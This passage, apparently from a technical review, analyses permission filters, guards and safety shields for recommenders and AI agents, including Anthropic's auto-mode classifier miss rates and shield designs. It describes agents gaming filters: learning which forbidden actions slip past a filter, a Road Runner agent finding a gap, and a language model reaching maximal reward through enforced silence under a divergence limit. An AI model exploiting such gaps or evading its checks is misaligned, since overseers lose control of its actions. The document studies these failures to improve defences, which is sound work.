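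Some rules apply to the whole list. Ten diet videos in a row may be unacceptable even if one is acceptable, but a function that evaluates each video separately gives all ten the same result. The filter could fill the list one place at a time and add the videos already chosen to the situation s. Carroll and colleagues leave requests about the whole feed, such as "half of this type and half of that", to future work.

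### No feedback on removed items

If a filter removes a thriller from a child's account, the recommender gets no rating for it there, and its estimate of how much the child would like the film stays uncertain. Thompson sampling may keep ranking the film highly because of that uncertainty. This does no harm while the filter works. When the child is older and the parent relaxes the rule, the recommender will have no ratings from this account for the newly permitted films and will have to explore them.

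The lack of feedback causes a more serious problem for the filter. Viewers can report a forbidden video that the filter permits, but they never see an allowed video that it refuses, so only the video's maker is likely to complain. A classifier retrained on viewers' complaints will therefore learn much more from its false permits than from its false refusals, and become stricter over time. To correct this, a platform could send a random sample of refused items to human reviewers.

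Kuaishou's system partly avoids the problem because it checks many videos that people have already watched, so it can use comments and reports that a filter acting before the first viewing would not have. Each day, the developers collect videos with many reports, dislikes or negative comments, along with popular and high-quality ones. They look for cases where KuaiMod's label conflicts with viewers' reactions, have people decide the correct label, and retrain the model. KuaiMod also uses viewers' comments when it can't classify a video confidently from its content.

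### Filters on working platforms

Lu and colleagues report a test that used KuaiMod's verdicts to remove videos from two of Kuaishou's apps, each with over 10 million daily users. Reports of bad videos fell by 24.34% in one app and 18.98% in the other, compared with users who had no filter. The number of daily users and the total time they spent barely changed. This is good evidence that a learned filter can remove unwanted content from a large recommender without driving people away. The test covered only videos that viewers had already reported more than five times, so some people had to see each bad video first.

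The error rates may explain this restriction. On a test set of 1,000 videos, KuaiMod caught 84.6% of the 422 that broke the rules, missing about 65, and wrongly refused about 11 of the 578 allowed ones. The test set included only videos on which human annotators had agreed, so ordinary videos are probably harder. Kuaishou checks about 600,000 uploads a day. If 1% of them break the rules, then at these error rates KuaiMod would make about 5,100 correct refusals, 900 false permits and 11,300 false refusals a day. More than two thirds of the refused videos would be harmless. Among videos with many reports, the share that break the rules is much higher, and so is the share of refusals that are correct.

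On its main site, Kuaishou also feeds KuaiMod's labels into the personalised ranking, because a video that suits an adult may not suit a minor. A strict filter still blocks videos that break the law or could cause severe harm. Total viewing time rose by 0.063% in a test of this arrangement. The published results for the test cover app use but not what minors saw, so they don't show whether the arrangement protected anyone.

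*UNIVID (2026)*, which describes another deployed system for moderating short videos, reports 42.7% less "violation leakage" (false permits) and 37.0% less "overkill" (false refusals) than the earlier system. These relative figures do not give the new system's error rates. But the fall in both suggests that the new classifier is better at distinguishing violating videos from acceptable ones, since changing the threshold alone would not have reduced both kinds of error.

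Even relative figures are missing for X. Bekavac and Mayer found that the Grok labels feed the four filters, the ranking model and a further adjustment to the scores, so X's design also combines filtering with blending. The labels are switched off by default in the published code, but X sets the real value elsewhere. The code also omits Grok's instructions and the definitions of labels such as "spam". Outsiders can see that the filters exist but not whether they are running, what they forbid or how many legitimate posts they remove.

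### Controls that users set themselves

Users can write some permission rules directly. X published newer code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A walk-through by the newsletter codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See* lists ten filters that run before scoring. One removes posts containing words the user has muted, an explicit rule that no predicted reward can override.

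Other controls look like filters but reduce content rather than block it. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to test TikTok's "Not Interested" button. They had an account watch every cooking video it received, then copied its viewing history to new accounts that responded to cooking videos in different ways. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching, 16% for accounts that skipped the videos, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The button worked well, cutting the share to about the level of an account with no history.

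In the next phase, some accounts that had shown no interest in the topic for 200 videos started watching it again. Among those that had only skipped videos, the topic returned, relative to accounts that kept skipping, in all five cooking runs, four of five fitness runs and two of five sports betting runs. It also returned in some cooking and fitness runs after "Not Interested". A blend behaves this way because new viewing raises a score that the earlier signal had lowered. For recipes, that is probably what the user wants. Someone trying to give up betting needs a filter that stays in place until they deliberately remove it, because the rule is meant for moments of weakness. Each result rests on five runs per topic, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok (2025)* warns that findings from such audits reproduce poorly and soon go out of date.

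Carroll and colleagues' CTRL-Rec accepts requests in plain language, such as "Never recommend me war movies". A language model judges in advance how well sample films fit sample requests, and the researchers train a faster model to imitate these judgements. The system adds this faster model's predictions to the usual engagement score, so the request affects a war film's score but does not rule the film out. The researchers mention a threshold filter as an alternative but did not use one.

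They also found that a weighted sum of the raw scores worked poorly, probably because the two kinds of score had very different spreads. If nearly all permission scores lie between 0.45 and 0.55, for example, reward will determine the order even at a moderate weight. They therefore ranked all the films by each score and combined the ranks, with a weight of 0.995 on the request. In a catalogue of 87,000 films, the film ranked first for engagement could still overtake the one ranked last for engagement, even if the latter was up to 437 places higher on the request.

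Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried the system with and without the language requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 with only genre and decade filters, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked about as many films as interesting in both conditions. The users evidently liked stating what they wanted, but the ratings don't measure how often the system recommended the kind of film a user had asked never to see.

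Someone also has to choose the weight. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles? (2026)*, users moved sliders for topics and political stance, but the researchers fixed the balance between these settings and predicted likes. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to tune the weight by comparing versions on live users, though they say users could set it themselves. A platform that judges the versions by engagement has an incentive to give prohibitions little weight. The same incentive applies when it sets a filter's threshold, but not when a user mutes a word, because a muted word has no weight to adjust.

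### One filter behind both kinds of agent

None of these studies used the same learned permission function to check both a reinforcement learner and a recommender, so the claim that a filter is independent of its agent is untested across these two types of agent. Saunders and colleagues moved their Pong classifier between agents, but all the agents were reinforcement learners playing the same game. Rossi and Mattei mention an extension of the film bandit to reinforcement learning, in which a bandit switches between or mixes several policies. This extends the blend to longer tasks but does not test a shared filter.

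A direct test would need two agents that choose films from the same catalogue, a bandit that maximises the next rating and a reinforcement learner that maximises viewing over a month. Researchers could train one classifier on one parent's verdicts, use it to check both agents, and compare its false permits and false refusals per 1,000 proposals. The error rates could differ because the reinforcement learner might favour long series and cliffhangers, while the bandit might favour popular single films.

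## Wrong verdicts: new situations, new agents and selection

Developers usually estimate a permission classifier's error rate by testing it on labelled cases held out from training. This gives a fair estimate for similar cases from the same agent. It overstates how well the filter protects in use, because the filter then has to judge situations that nobody labelled, may have to check a different agent, and receives proposals that the agent has selected for their reward.

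The held-out cases also have weaknesses. Forbidden actions are rare, so the estimated false-permit rate often depends on few examples. If a classifier catches all 120 forbidden actions in a held-out set, the 95% upper limit on its false-permit rate is still about 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 forbidden examples with no misses. If the labellers wrongly approved some actions, the same kinds of mistake appear in both the training set and the held-out set, so the test marks the classifier correct when it repeats them.

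### From an error rate to a number of failures

Suppose a filter has a false-permit rate of 0.001. If an agent makes 10,000 forbidden proposals, 10 of them should pass on average.

For a catastrophe, the more important number is the chance that even one action passes. If an agent can try n distinct forbidden actions, and each passes independently with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

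With 100 actions and p = 0.01, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A classifier that misjudges one action usually misjudges similar ones too, so its errors are rarely independent. If the average error rate stays the same, this clustering makes the classifier less likely to wrongly permit any action, but it permits more of them when it fails. In the extreme case, it gives all 100 actions the same verdict, so the chance of any false permit is only 1%, but a failure permits all 100. The average number of false permits is 1 with or without clustering.

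A filter with fixed weights returns the same verdict each time an agent repeats an action, whether or not that verdict was right. Repeating one action therefore doesn't add to the risk of a wrong permission the way trying 100 different actions does. Repeats do add to the risk if the filter samples its answer from a language model, because the verdict can change.

The 1% pass rate is an average over the forbidden actions in the labels. An agent that learns from refusals will come to favour actions that are more likely to pass, so its forbidden actions will get through more often than that. If it tries 100 forbidden actions and each has an independent 0.05 probability of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%.

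### Situations the labels do not contain

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a permission classifier that checks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send out private data, and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic treats 17% as the realistic figure, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

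In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The correct verdict on the same action can therefore vary with what the user has authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guards on this by presenting each of its 40 scenarios with four different authorisations. A held-out set with only one authorisation per scenario would not show whether the classifier takes authorisation into account.

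Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent stress test of the same Anthropic classifier. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that external testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Many of the out-of-scope actions were probably edits to files inside the project folder, which Anthropic allows without calling the classifier because users can review them afterwards. Stress tests use deliberately difficult cases, so 81% is not an estimate for ordinary work. But testing the classifier on held-out labels does not cover actions that never reach it.

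Other guards have similar trouble with unfamiliar cases:

- *AgentDoG* (2026) tested existing guards on long records of agents using tools. Many of these guards had learned mainly from single messages or short dialogues. One of them, ShieldGemma, recognised fewer than 10% of the unsafe records.
- *OSGuard* (2026) tested DeAction, a guard for computer-operating agents that came from another benchmark. It was right about 58% of the new actions, and its errors leaned towards permitting unsafe ones.
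- *StepGuard* (2026) found that one guard judged complete records better than the general model it was built on, but judged single steps worse. A permission filter has to judge single steps.

Pandya and colleagues argue that guards that rely on labelled datasets are brittle in new hazardous situations. They train their own guard on simulated outcomes instead. This avoids gaps in the labels, but the guard can still go wrong wherever the simulator differs from the real world.

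### A different agent

As with the film filter that mistook adult cartoons for children's films, a new agent can raise the error rate simply by proposing the difficult cases more often. Suppose a classifier wrongly permits 0.5% of familiar forbidden actions and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 1% of the old agent's forbidden proposals are unfamiliar, the overall false-permit rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.9%.

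If the new agent's share is 20%, the rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.4%.

The classifier has not changed, and a test on the old labels would still give 0.9%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured a similar effect in programs written by language models. Their checker was a standard set of tests for each task, and a false pass was a program that passed these tests but failed a more thorough set. With the same checker, weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate than stronger ones. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

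The experiment is good evidence that a checker's error rate varies between agents. But none of the programs in the experiment was forbidden, and the result does not imply that stronger agents are safer behind a permission filter. A stronger agent may make fewer accidental mistakes and also be better at finding actions that the filter misjudges.

In *RAIL Guard* (2026), four language models used tools behind the same check. The check reduced their average unsafe rate from 10.6% to 7.7%, but the rate with the check ranged from 5.2% to 13.2% across models. Some of this range comes from how often each model proposed unsafe actions rather than from the check's errors. Even so, an operator cannot assume that the average will apply to a new model.

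The Pong classifier missed no violations by other agents, but its rule was so simple that those agents had little chance to produce an unfamiliar one.

### Selection by reward

Suppose an agent has 200 possible actions in some situation, 100 allowed and 100 forbidden, and the filter wrongly permits each forbidden action with probability 0.01. An agent that proposes actions at random will execute a forbidden one in 0.5% of its steps on average.

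Now suppose that every forbidden action gives more reward than any allowed one. An agent that tries them all and maximises reward will settle on the highest-reward action the filter permits. If the filter's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that this action is forbidden, in which case the agent will take it at every step. The false-permit rate on labelled cases is 1% for both agents.

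If m forbidden actions earn more reward than the best allowed one, and the filter wrongly allows each of them independently with probability p, the chance that the agent settles on a forbidden action is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. The reward determines m, and the filter determines p. With m = 100 and p = 0.01, the chance is 63%. Cutting either m to 10 or p to 0.001 lowers it to about 10%. Developers who already have a filter can therefore still gain a lot by correcting a reward that makes forbidden actions attractive. If no forbidden action earns more than the best allowed one, m is 0 and this kind of selection does no harm.

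Selection also makes the filter's records misleading. As the agent learns to avoid refusals, the log records fewer of them, and a growing share of the forbidden actions the agent still proposes are ones the filter wrongly allows. Refusals can fall because the agent has learned the prohibition or because it has found a gap in the filter, as the Road Runner agent did through random exploration.

An agent built on a language model can also produce reasons for its actions, which may influence a classifier that reads them. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages and the outputs of its tools from the classifier's input, leaving the user's messages and the proposed commands. This also removes information about where details came from, so if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

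### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another way to restrain a reward maximiser is to keep its behaviour close to that of a trusted person. Developers of language models commonly do something like this with a measure called KL divergence. For a single decision, let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a, and β(a) the probability under a reference policy. Then

KL(π‖β) = the sum over all actions of π(a) × ln(π(a) / β(a)).

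If the reference policy were a person who never does X, a limit on the agent's divergence from it would rule out X completely, because the divergence is infinite if the agent ever does X. In practice the reference policy is a learned model of the person, and *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit can then fail to control a capable agent.

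Their argument has four steps:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor cannot be certain what the person would do. It has to give some probability to actions the person would never take.
2. The agent can turn these small probabilities into large ones. If the predictor gives a pattern of behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000, following the pattern with certainty uses up ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, of the permitted divergence. This cost is the same however long the pattern continues.
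3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward can have short descriptions, even if they are very unlike human behaviour.
4. A predictor that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation and gives shorter ones more weight. Once something unprecedented has happened, some policy gets nearly maximal reward while keeping its divergence from the predictor fairly small. The bound on this divergence depends mainly on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, not on how safely the person behaves. More training data helps very little, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring, and the largest safe limit on divergence grows extremely slowly.

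They also fine-tuned a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The agent earned more reward when the simulated student's replies had more positive sentiment, and an empty reply counted as neutral. When its divergence from the original model was limited to 20 units over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The agent used much of the allowed divergence early to establish the silence, and maintaining it then required little more. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's conversations better in 88.7% of comparisons.

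With a limit of 10 units, the agent only partly succeeded in producing silence. Even that limit is looser than it looks, because it lets an agent always follow any pattern that the reference model gives a 1 in 22,000 chance.

The experiment is good evidence that simple, unusual behaviour adds little divergence. It doesn't test whether near-optimal policies are generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems they studied are too weak to show the full failure. The ideal predictor in their proof also cannot be built.

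The theorem does not apply directly to a permission function, which returns verdicts rather than limiting how far the agent's probabilities may move. This helps in one way, because the filter blocks a refused action regardless of its reward or how much divergence the agent has saved up. The filter's training data also includes forbidden actions, whereas an imitator learns only from what the person did.

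But the first two steps of the argument have close counterparts in permission filters. The labels leave many verdicts in unfamiliar situations undetermined, and the agent can favour actions that the filter happens to permit. A threshold can even make this worse, because a limit on divergence penalises unlikely behaviour, while an action that scores just below the refusal threshold carries no penalty and the agent can take it at every step. The argument therefore applies most strongly to filters that permit any action they have no evidence against.

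### Labelling the new agent's proposals

The most direct remedy is to run the new agent, label a sample of its proposals and retrain the classifier. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) trained an existing guard on newly generated records of agent behaviour. The retrained guard caught 90.3% of the harmful cases in the paper's benchmark, and preliminary evidence suggested that the improvement carried over to another benchmark.

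Selection makes the worst errors fairly easy to find. If the agent has settled on a wrongly permitted action and takes it in 5% of its steps, a random sample of 60 executed actions will include it with 95% probability. Labellers need to sample actions that passed the filter, because refusals contain no false permits. By the time they find the error, the agent has already taken the forbidden action many times. This is tolerable in a simulator or when the action is recommending a mildly unsuitable film, but not when the damage is irreversible.

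One round of testing and repair may not be enough either. Suppose the filter wrongly allows three forbidden actions that raise the agent's reward, and each repair blocks only one of them. After each repair, the agent switches to an action that is still allowed. The developers need three rounds to fix the gaps and a fourth to find out that none is left. If their new labels cover what the gaps have in common, one round might fix all three. Retraining can also create new gaps, so they should repeat the earlier tests each time.

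### Refusing or asking in unfamiliar cases

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. Once every action has its minimum, the remaining probability goes to asking for help.

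If the set includes a correct model of the person, the imitator assigns probability 0 to any action the person would never take. A limit on divergence from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. In theory, requests for help also become rare over time. But the method requires too much computation to be practical. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a group of trained models as a substitute where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

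The nearest equivalent for a permission filter is to train several classifiers and permit an action only if all of them permit it. Suppose each of five classifiers wrongly permits 1% of forbidden actions and wrongly refuses 1% of allowed ones. If their errors were independent, almost no forbidden action would pass, and the false-refusal rate would rise to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. But classifiers trained on the same labels tend to share their errors. If no label covers some situation, all five may permit the same forbidden action, and the filter may refuse more allowed actions elsewhere without blocking that one.

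A filter can reduce the harm from unnecessary refusals by asking a person. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses a language model for doubtful cases. In these cases, it at most issues a warning or requests a review. This avoids blocking allowed actions outright, but it also leaves some forbidden ones to reviewers, who often approve what they should refuse.

### Calibrated thresholds

Developers can also choose the threshold so that the false-permit rate stays below a target. Suppose they have 999 labelled forbidden actions that they did not use in training. They rank these by score and set the filter to refuse anything that scores at least as high as the tenth lowest. A new forbidden action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking once it is added, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing among the lowest ten and passing.

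This guarantee holds for any classifier, although a poor one will need a threshold that refuses many allowed actions. The guarantee requires the new action to come from the same source as the labelled ones. A different agent, or one that has learned which actions pass, breaks this condition, and the threshold then has to be set again on new labels. *AgentTrust* found that the right confidence threshold depended on the model's provider, so changing providers can also require a new threshold.

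Anthropic publishes error rates for a two-stage filter, both for the first stage alone and for the two stages together. The fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and the slower second stage rechecks only the actions the first one flags. The first stage alone would miss 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions and block 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, the filter misses 17% and blocks 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many false permits in exchange for about 95% fewer false refusals.

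### Guards updated in use

In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) update a filter using what happens while it runs. Their system keeps a written store of safety instructions, permissions and past lessons, which it revises after every task. A small guard model judges risky steps. They periodically retrain the guard on its earlier verdicts and the feedback that followed, with a larger penalty for missing an unsafe action than for blocking a safe one.

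The system worked through a sequence of 1,024 tasks and could learn only from those it had already completed. With the written instructions and the filter both fixed, 28.4% of tasks had an unsafe outcome. Updating the instructions lowered this to 18.0%, and also retraining the filter after the first 512 tasks lowered it to 14.0%. Task success rose from 43.8% to 75.2% with the updated instructions, and to 76.1% with retraining as well. Most of the improvement came from the instructions. Some of these guide the agent as well as the filter, so better verdicts explain only part of the improvement.

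The results in new scenarios were mixed. In 200 unseen tasks with attacks on the agent, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% with the fixed system to zero with the updated one. In 100 unseen tasks from the general safety benchmark, the rate rose from 17% to 23%, and returned to 17% only after further retraining on the whole sequence. With 100 tasks, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement over the fixed system on this benchmark.

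Cheng and colleagues also tested the guard alone on two other benchmarks, R-Judge and ATBench, before and after retraining. The retrained guard caught more unsafe cases on both, but also wrongly flagged more safe ones. The table compares these changes with the effect of using only Anthropic's stricter first stage. The last column is calculated assuming that 1% of proposals are forbidden.

| Change | False permits | False refusals | Extra false refusals per false permit avoided |
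|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the guard, R-Judge | 15.6% → 14.5% | 13.6% → 14.0% | 36 |
| Retraining the guard, ATBench | 27.3% → 24.5% | 10.4% → 11.7% | 44 |
| Anthropic's first stage alone | 17% → 6.6% | 0.4% → 8.5% | 77 |

The parent who considered one unsuitable film as bad as 50 wrongly hidden ones would accept the first two exchanges and reject the third. If 10% of proposals were forbidden, the figures in the last column would fall to about 3, 4 and 7, and the parent would accept all three. The rows come from different test sets, so they do not show which method is better.

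A deployed filter would also have less feedback to learn from than the one in the SafeCoEvo experiment, where the benchmark supplied feedback after every task. *LiSA* (2026) describes deployment as a setting where failures are sparse, feedback consists of occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical. An unsafe action that nobody noticed would produce no feedback, or might be recorded as a success.

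### What a false refusal costs

A false refusal can do little harm if the agent has another way to do its task. The pre-action check in *RAIL Guard* had no measurable effect on how many tasks the agents completed. Anthropic returns the reason for each refusal to the agent and tells it to look for a safer approach, so after a false refusal the agent usually needs only one retry. But if false refusals keep happening, users may switch the guard off.

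Retries also give an agent more chances to get a forbidden action past the filter. In the programming experiments of Stroebl and colleagues, the best number of attempts was often below 10 when false passes were penalised, even if computing was free. For the least reliable models, it could be zero. Anthropic stops the agent and calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If the filter misses 17% of forbidden actions, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three independent attempts passes. The filter probably repeats many of its errors across attempts at the same goal, which would make the true figure lower, but a limit on refusals cannot reduce the risk below the 17% of the first attempt.

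## Harm that step-by-step permission does not prevent

Even a filter that classifies every action correctly can let an agent cause harm. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped lorry on a road with a speed limit of 20 metres per second. Each second, the car can speed up by 2 metres per second or slow down by 5 metres per second. Its filter blocks any action that would make the car break the speed limit or hit something within the next second. The car accelerates whenever the filter allows it.

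| Time | Speed | Distance to the lorry | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 60 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 12 m/s | 49 m | 14.4 m |
| 2 s | 14 m/s | 36 m | 19.6 m |
| 3 s | 16 m/s | 21 m | 25.6 m |
| 4 s | 18 m/s | 4 m | 32.4 m |

The filter permits all four accelerations, because each is legal and none causes a collision within a second. At 4 seconds it can permit no action, since even with full braking the car would hit the lorry at almost 17 metres per second. The crash became unavoidable with the third acceleration, which left the car 21 metres from the lorry when it needed 25.6 metres to stop.

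An engineer who worked out the stopping distances would forbid the third acceleration, and by that standard the filter made a false permit. But people who label actions usually answer a narrower question, such as whether the action immediately causes a collision. They would mark all four accelerations acceptable, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn to permit the actions that lead to the crash.

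### Locally avoidable harm

The Atari overseers could block catastrophes at the last moment because those catastrophes were what Saunders and colleagues call locally avoidable. Let U be the set of states in which the harm has happened. The harm is locally avoidable if every reachable state outside U has at least one action that cannot lead into U on the next step. A filter that blocks only the actions that could lead into U then always has an action to permit, and the agent never enters U.

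The car breaks this condition at 4 seconds, when it has not yet crashed but every action leads to a crash. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a state dangerous if events outside the agent's control can make the harm unavoidable, whatever the agent does. A program can find all such states by working backwards:

1. Start with the states in U.
2. Add every state in which, whichever action the agent takes, the environment can respond with a move into the set.
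3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

If a harm is locally avoidable, the first pass adds no reachable states. In the car example, the passes add the state at 4 seconds and then the state at 3 seconds, but not the state at 2 seconds, when the car could still stop.

A person could in principle label actions by this standard, and the labels would also cover delayed harm. But people who see each frame for a second or less are unlikely to do the backward calculation well.

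### Harm with no single wrong step

In the car example, one acceleration was the decisive mistake, but other harms build up without one. Suppose diet videos make up 10% of a viewer's feed, and the recommender raises their share by a fifth each week because the viewer watches them. After 12 weeks the share is 10% × 1.2¹², or about 89%. The filter permits every video because each is acceptable for this viewer. The feed is now almost all diet videos and may be making the viewer miserable, though there is no particular video that the filter should have refused.

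The filter would have to see the earlier recommendations, as with rules about a whole list. If a rule limited diet videos to 30% of recent recommendations, the filter would start refusing them in the seventh week. But somebody has to choose the 30%, and labels on single videos contain no information about it. The right limit also depends on the viewer and the subject, since a keen cook may want a feed that is 89% cooking.

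Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. In the invoice scenario from the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, an agent may copy rows into a file and may send files to the auditor, but it may not send the auditor a file of raw rows. Labellers can judge 50 types of action in a few minutes, but those types form 19,600 combinations of three. Most of these are harmless, so labellers would spend nearly all their time judging harmless combinations.

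An agent can also cause harm through the actions it leaves out. If a financial assistant shows a customer three permitted investments and omits a fourth that would suit the customer better, a filter that checks each one will pass all three. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) addresses this failure, among others. They propose generating the list of options outside the agent, and tested this in simulated financial decisions with an agent that tried to manipulate the process. The agent could no longer guarantee the outcome it preferred, but it could still make that outcome more likely. They think such control over options is often the main risk in regulated fields where decisions are irreversible. Their tests show that this control can be limited, but not that it is the main risk.

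Finally, a filter may lack information it needs. Suppose two people share an account containing $500, and each has an assistant that may spend up to $300. Each assistant's filter receives only that assistant's spending and the morning's balance. Both filters permit a $300 purchase, and together the purchases overdraw the account by $100. More labels would not help, because a filter that receives the same input in two situations that call for different verdicts must get one of them wrong. Each filter needs more information, in this case the other assistant's pending purchases.

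### How a shield looks ahead

A model-based shield does the backward calculation that a labeller cannot. Its designer supplies the set U of forbidden states, a model that gives the probability of each next state, and a limit δ on the acceptable risk. For each action, the program then computes the probability of ending up in U within h steps if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

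risk_h(s, a) = the sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V_{h−1}(s′),

where V_h(s) = the lowest risk_h(s, a) of any action a.

V is always 1 for a state in U, and V₀ is 0 for every other state. The shield permits the action if risk_h(s, a) ≤ δ.

A drone example adapted from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how the calculation works. The drone flies over a grid with two rows, A in the south and B in the north. A building occupies cells 5A and 5B at the eastern end. The drone can move north or east, but with probability 0.1 the wind carries it diagonally to the north-east instead. It lands safely as soon as it reaches any free cell in row B.

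| Cell and move | Next cell | Risk within one move | Risk within two moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A, north | 3B (90%) or 4B (10%) | 0 | 0 |
| 3A, east | 4A (90%) or 4B (10%) | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4A, north | 4B (90%) or 5B (10%) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4A, east | 5A (90%) or 5B (10%) | 1 | 1 |

Moving east from 3A cannot hit the building immediately, but it has a 0.9 probability of taking the drone to 4A, where even the safer move has a risk of 0.1. The risk within two moves is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.09. With a risk limit of 0.05, a shield that checks one move ahead permits the move east, but if the drone reaches 4A, every move there exceeds the limit. A shield that checks two moves ahead blocks the move east, so the drone goes north.

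The same method would stop the car from hitting the lorry. At 2 seconds, the shield blocks acceleration because the car could not stop in time afterwards. It still allows the car to hold its speed for one more second, after which the lorry is 22 metres away and the car needs 19.6 metres to stop.

Where even a small risk is unacceptable, the designer can set δ to zero or assume the environment always makes the worst possible move. The guarantee then holds whatever the environment does, but the agent may earn much less reward. In one of the review's simulations, a drone had to deliver a package past buildings in wind that displaced it 5% of the time. With no risk allowed, it learned to fly around a building. With risk limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded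 drone or the one allowed no risk.

The designer also has to choose the time limit h. Without a limit, even a very unlikely event becomes almost certain to happen eventually, so the shield would block nearly everything. Natural choices for h are the length of the mission or the life of the battery.

### Small permitted risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose an agent makes four decisions. At each one it can choose a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1, and the designer wants the total risk to stay within 10%. The shield above permits the risky action the first time because the agent could be careful from then on. It permits the risky action at the other three decisions for the same reason. An agent that takes the risk every time fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

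The shield allows this because it ignores risks the agent has already taken and survived. If it counted them, it could permit the risky action only once. The review notes that shields that count past risks are harder to compute and tend to be conservative, since they restrict an agent for those risks even when nothing went wrong. Banning the risky action would work in this example, but in general a ban can leave the agent with no permitted action even when a safe policy exists.

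In 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proved with a small example that no design fully solves this problem. A fair coin sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe lever and a lever that always causes failure. The designer accepts a total failure probability of up to 50%. An agent that pulls the unsafe lever in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within this limit, but an agent that pulls it in both always fails.

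The shield has information only about what the agent does in one room, not what it would have done in the other. If it permits the bad lever in both rooms, it lets through the agent that always fails, but if it blocks the lever in either room, it interferes with an agent that met the requirement. A shield for probabilistic safety therefore cannot always both prevent unacceptable risk and avoid interfering with acceptable agents. A shield can do both for absolute safety, where the accepted probability is zero.

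In practice, the paper puts safety first and permits as much as possible within that constraint. Its shields first permit only the safest actions. They then add choices the agent has made or tried to make, one at a time, and keep each addition only if the riskiest behaviour the shield would permit still meets the limit. The shield must track each run's history, because an action that is acceptable after a cautious start can be unacceptable after a risky one.

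The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone that had learned to pursue reward without regard for safety. The limit on total risk was 20%.

| Shield | Probability of a forbidden outcome | Share of the agent's actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute safety | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the added risk of each step | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built while the agent runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
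| New shield, built beforehand from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The step-by-step limit had no effect here, even though the drone exceeded the total limit. The new shields kept the drone within that total and still permitted two to three times as many actions as the absolute shield. However, they need a lot of data. After 40,000 steps, most of the shields built from logs permitted nearly as many actions as they ever would, but the one for this drone was still improving.

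The shield built during use must also be updated only between runs. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent makes it, and may permit that choice from the next run onwards. The paper proves that updating after every step can let unsafe behaviour through, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself. The agent would in effect face a different shield in each branch of events, and the sum of the risks these shields permit could exceed the limit.

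### Shields learned from data

All these calculations require the probabilities in P, which are unknown in most applications. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, the program counts what happens after each action, estimates a range for every probability, and periodically recomputes the shield. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it.

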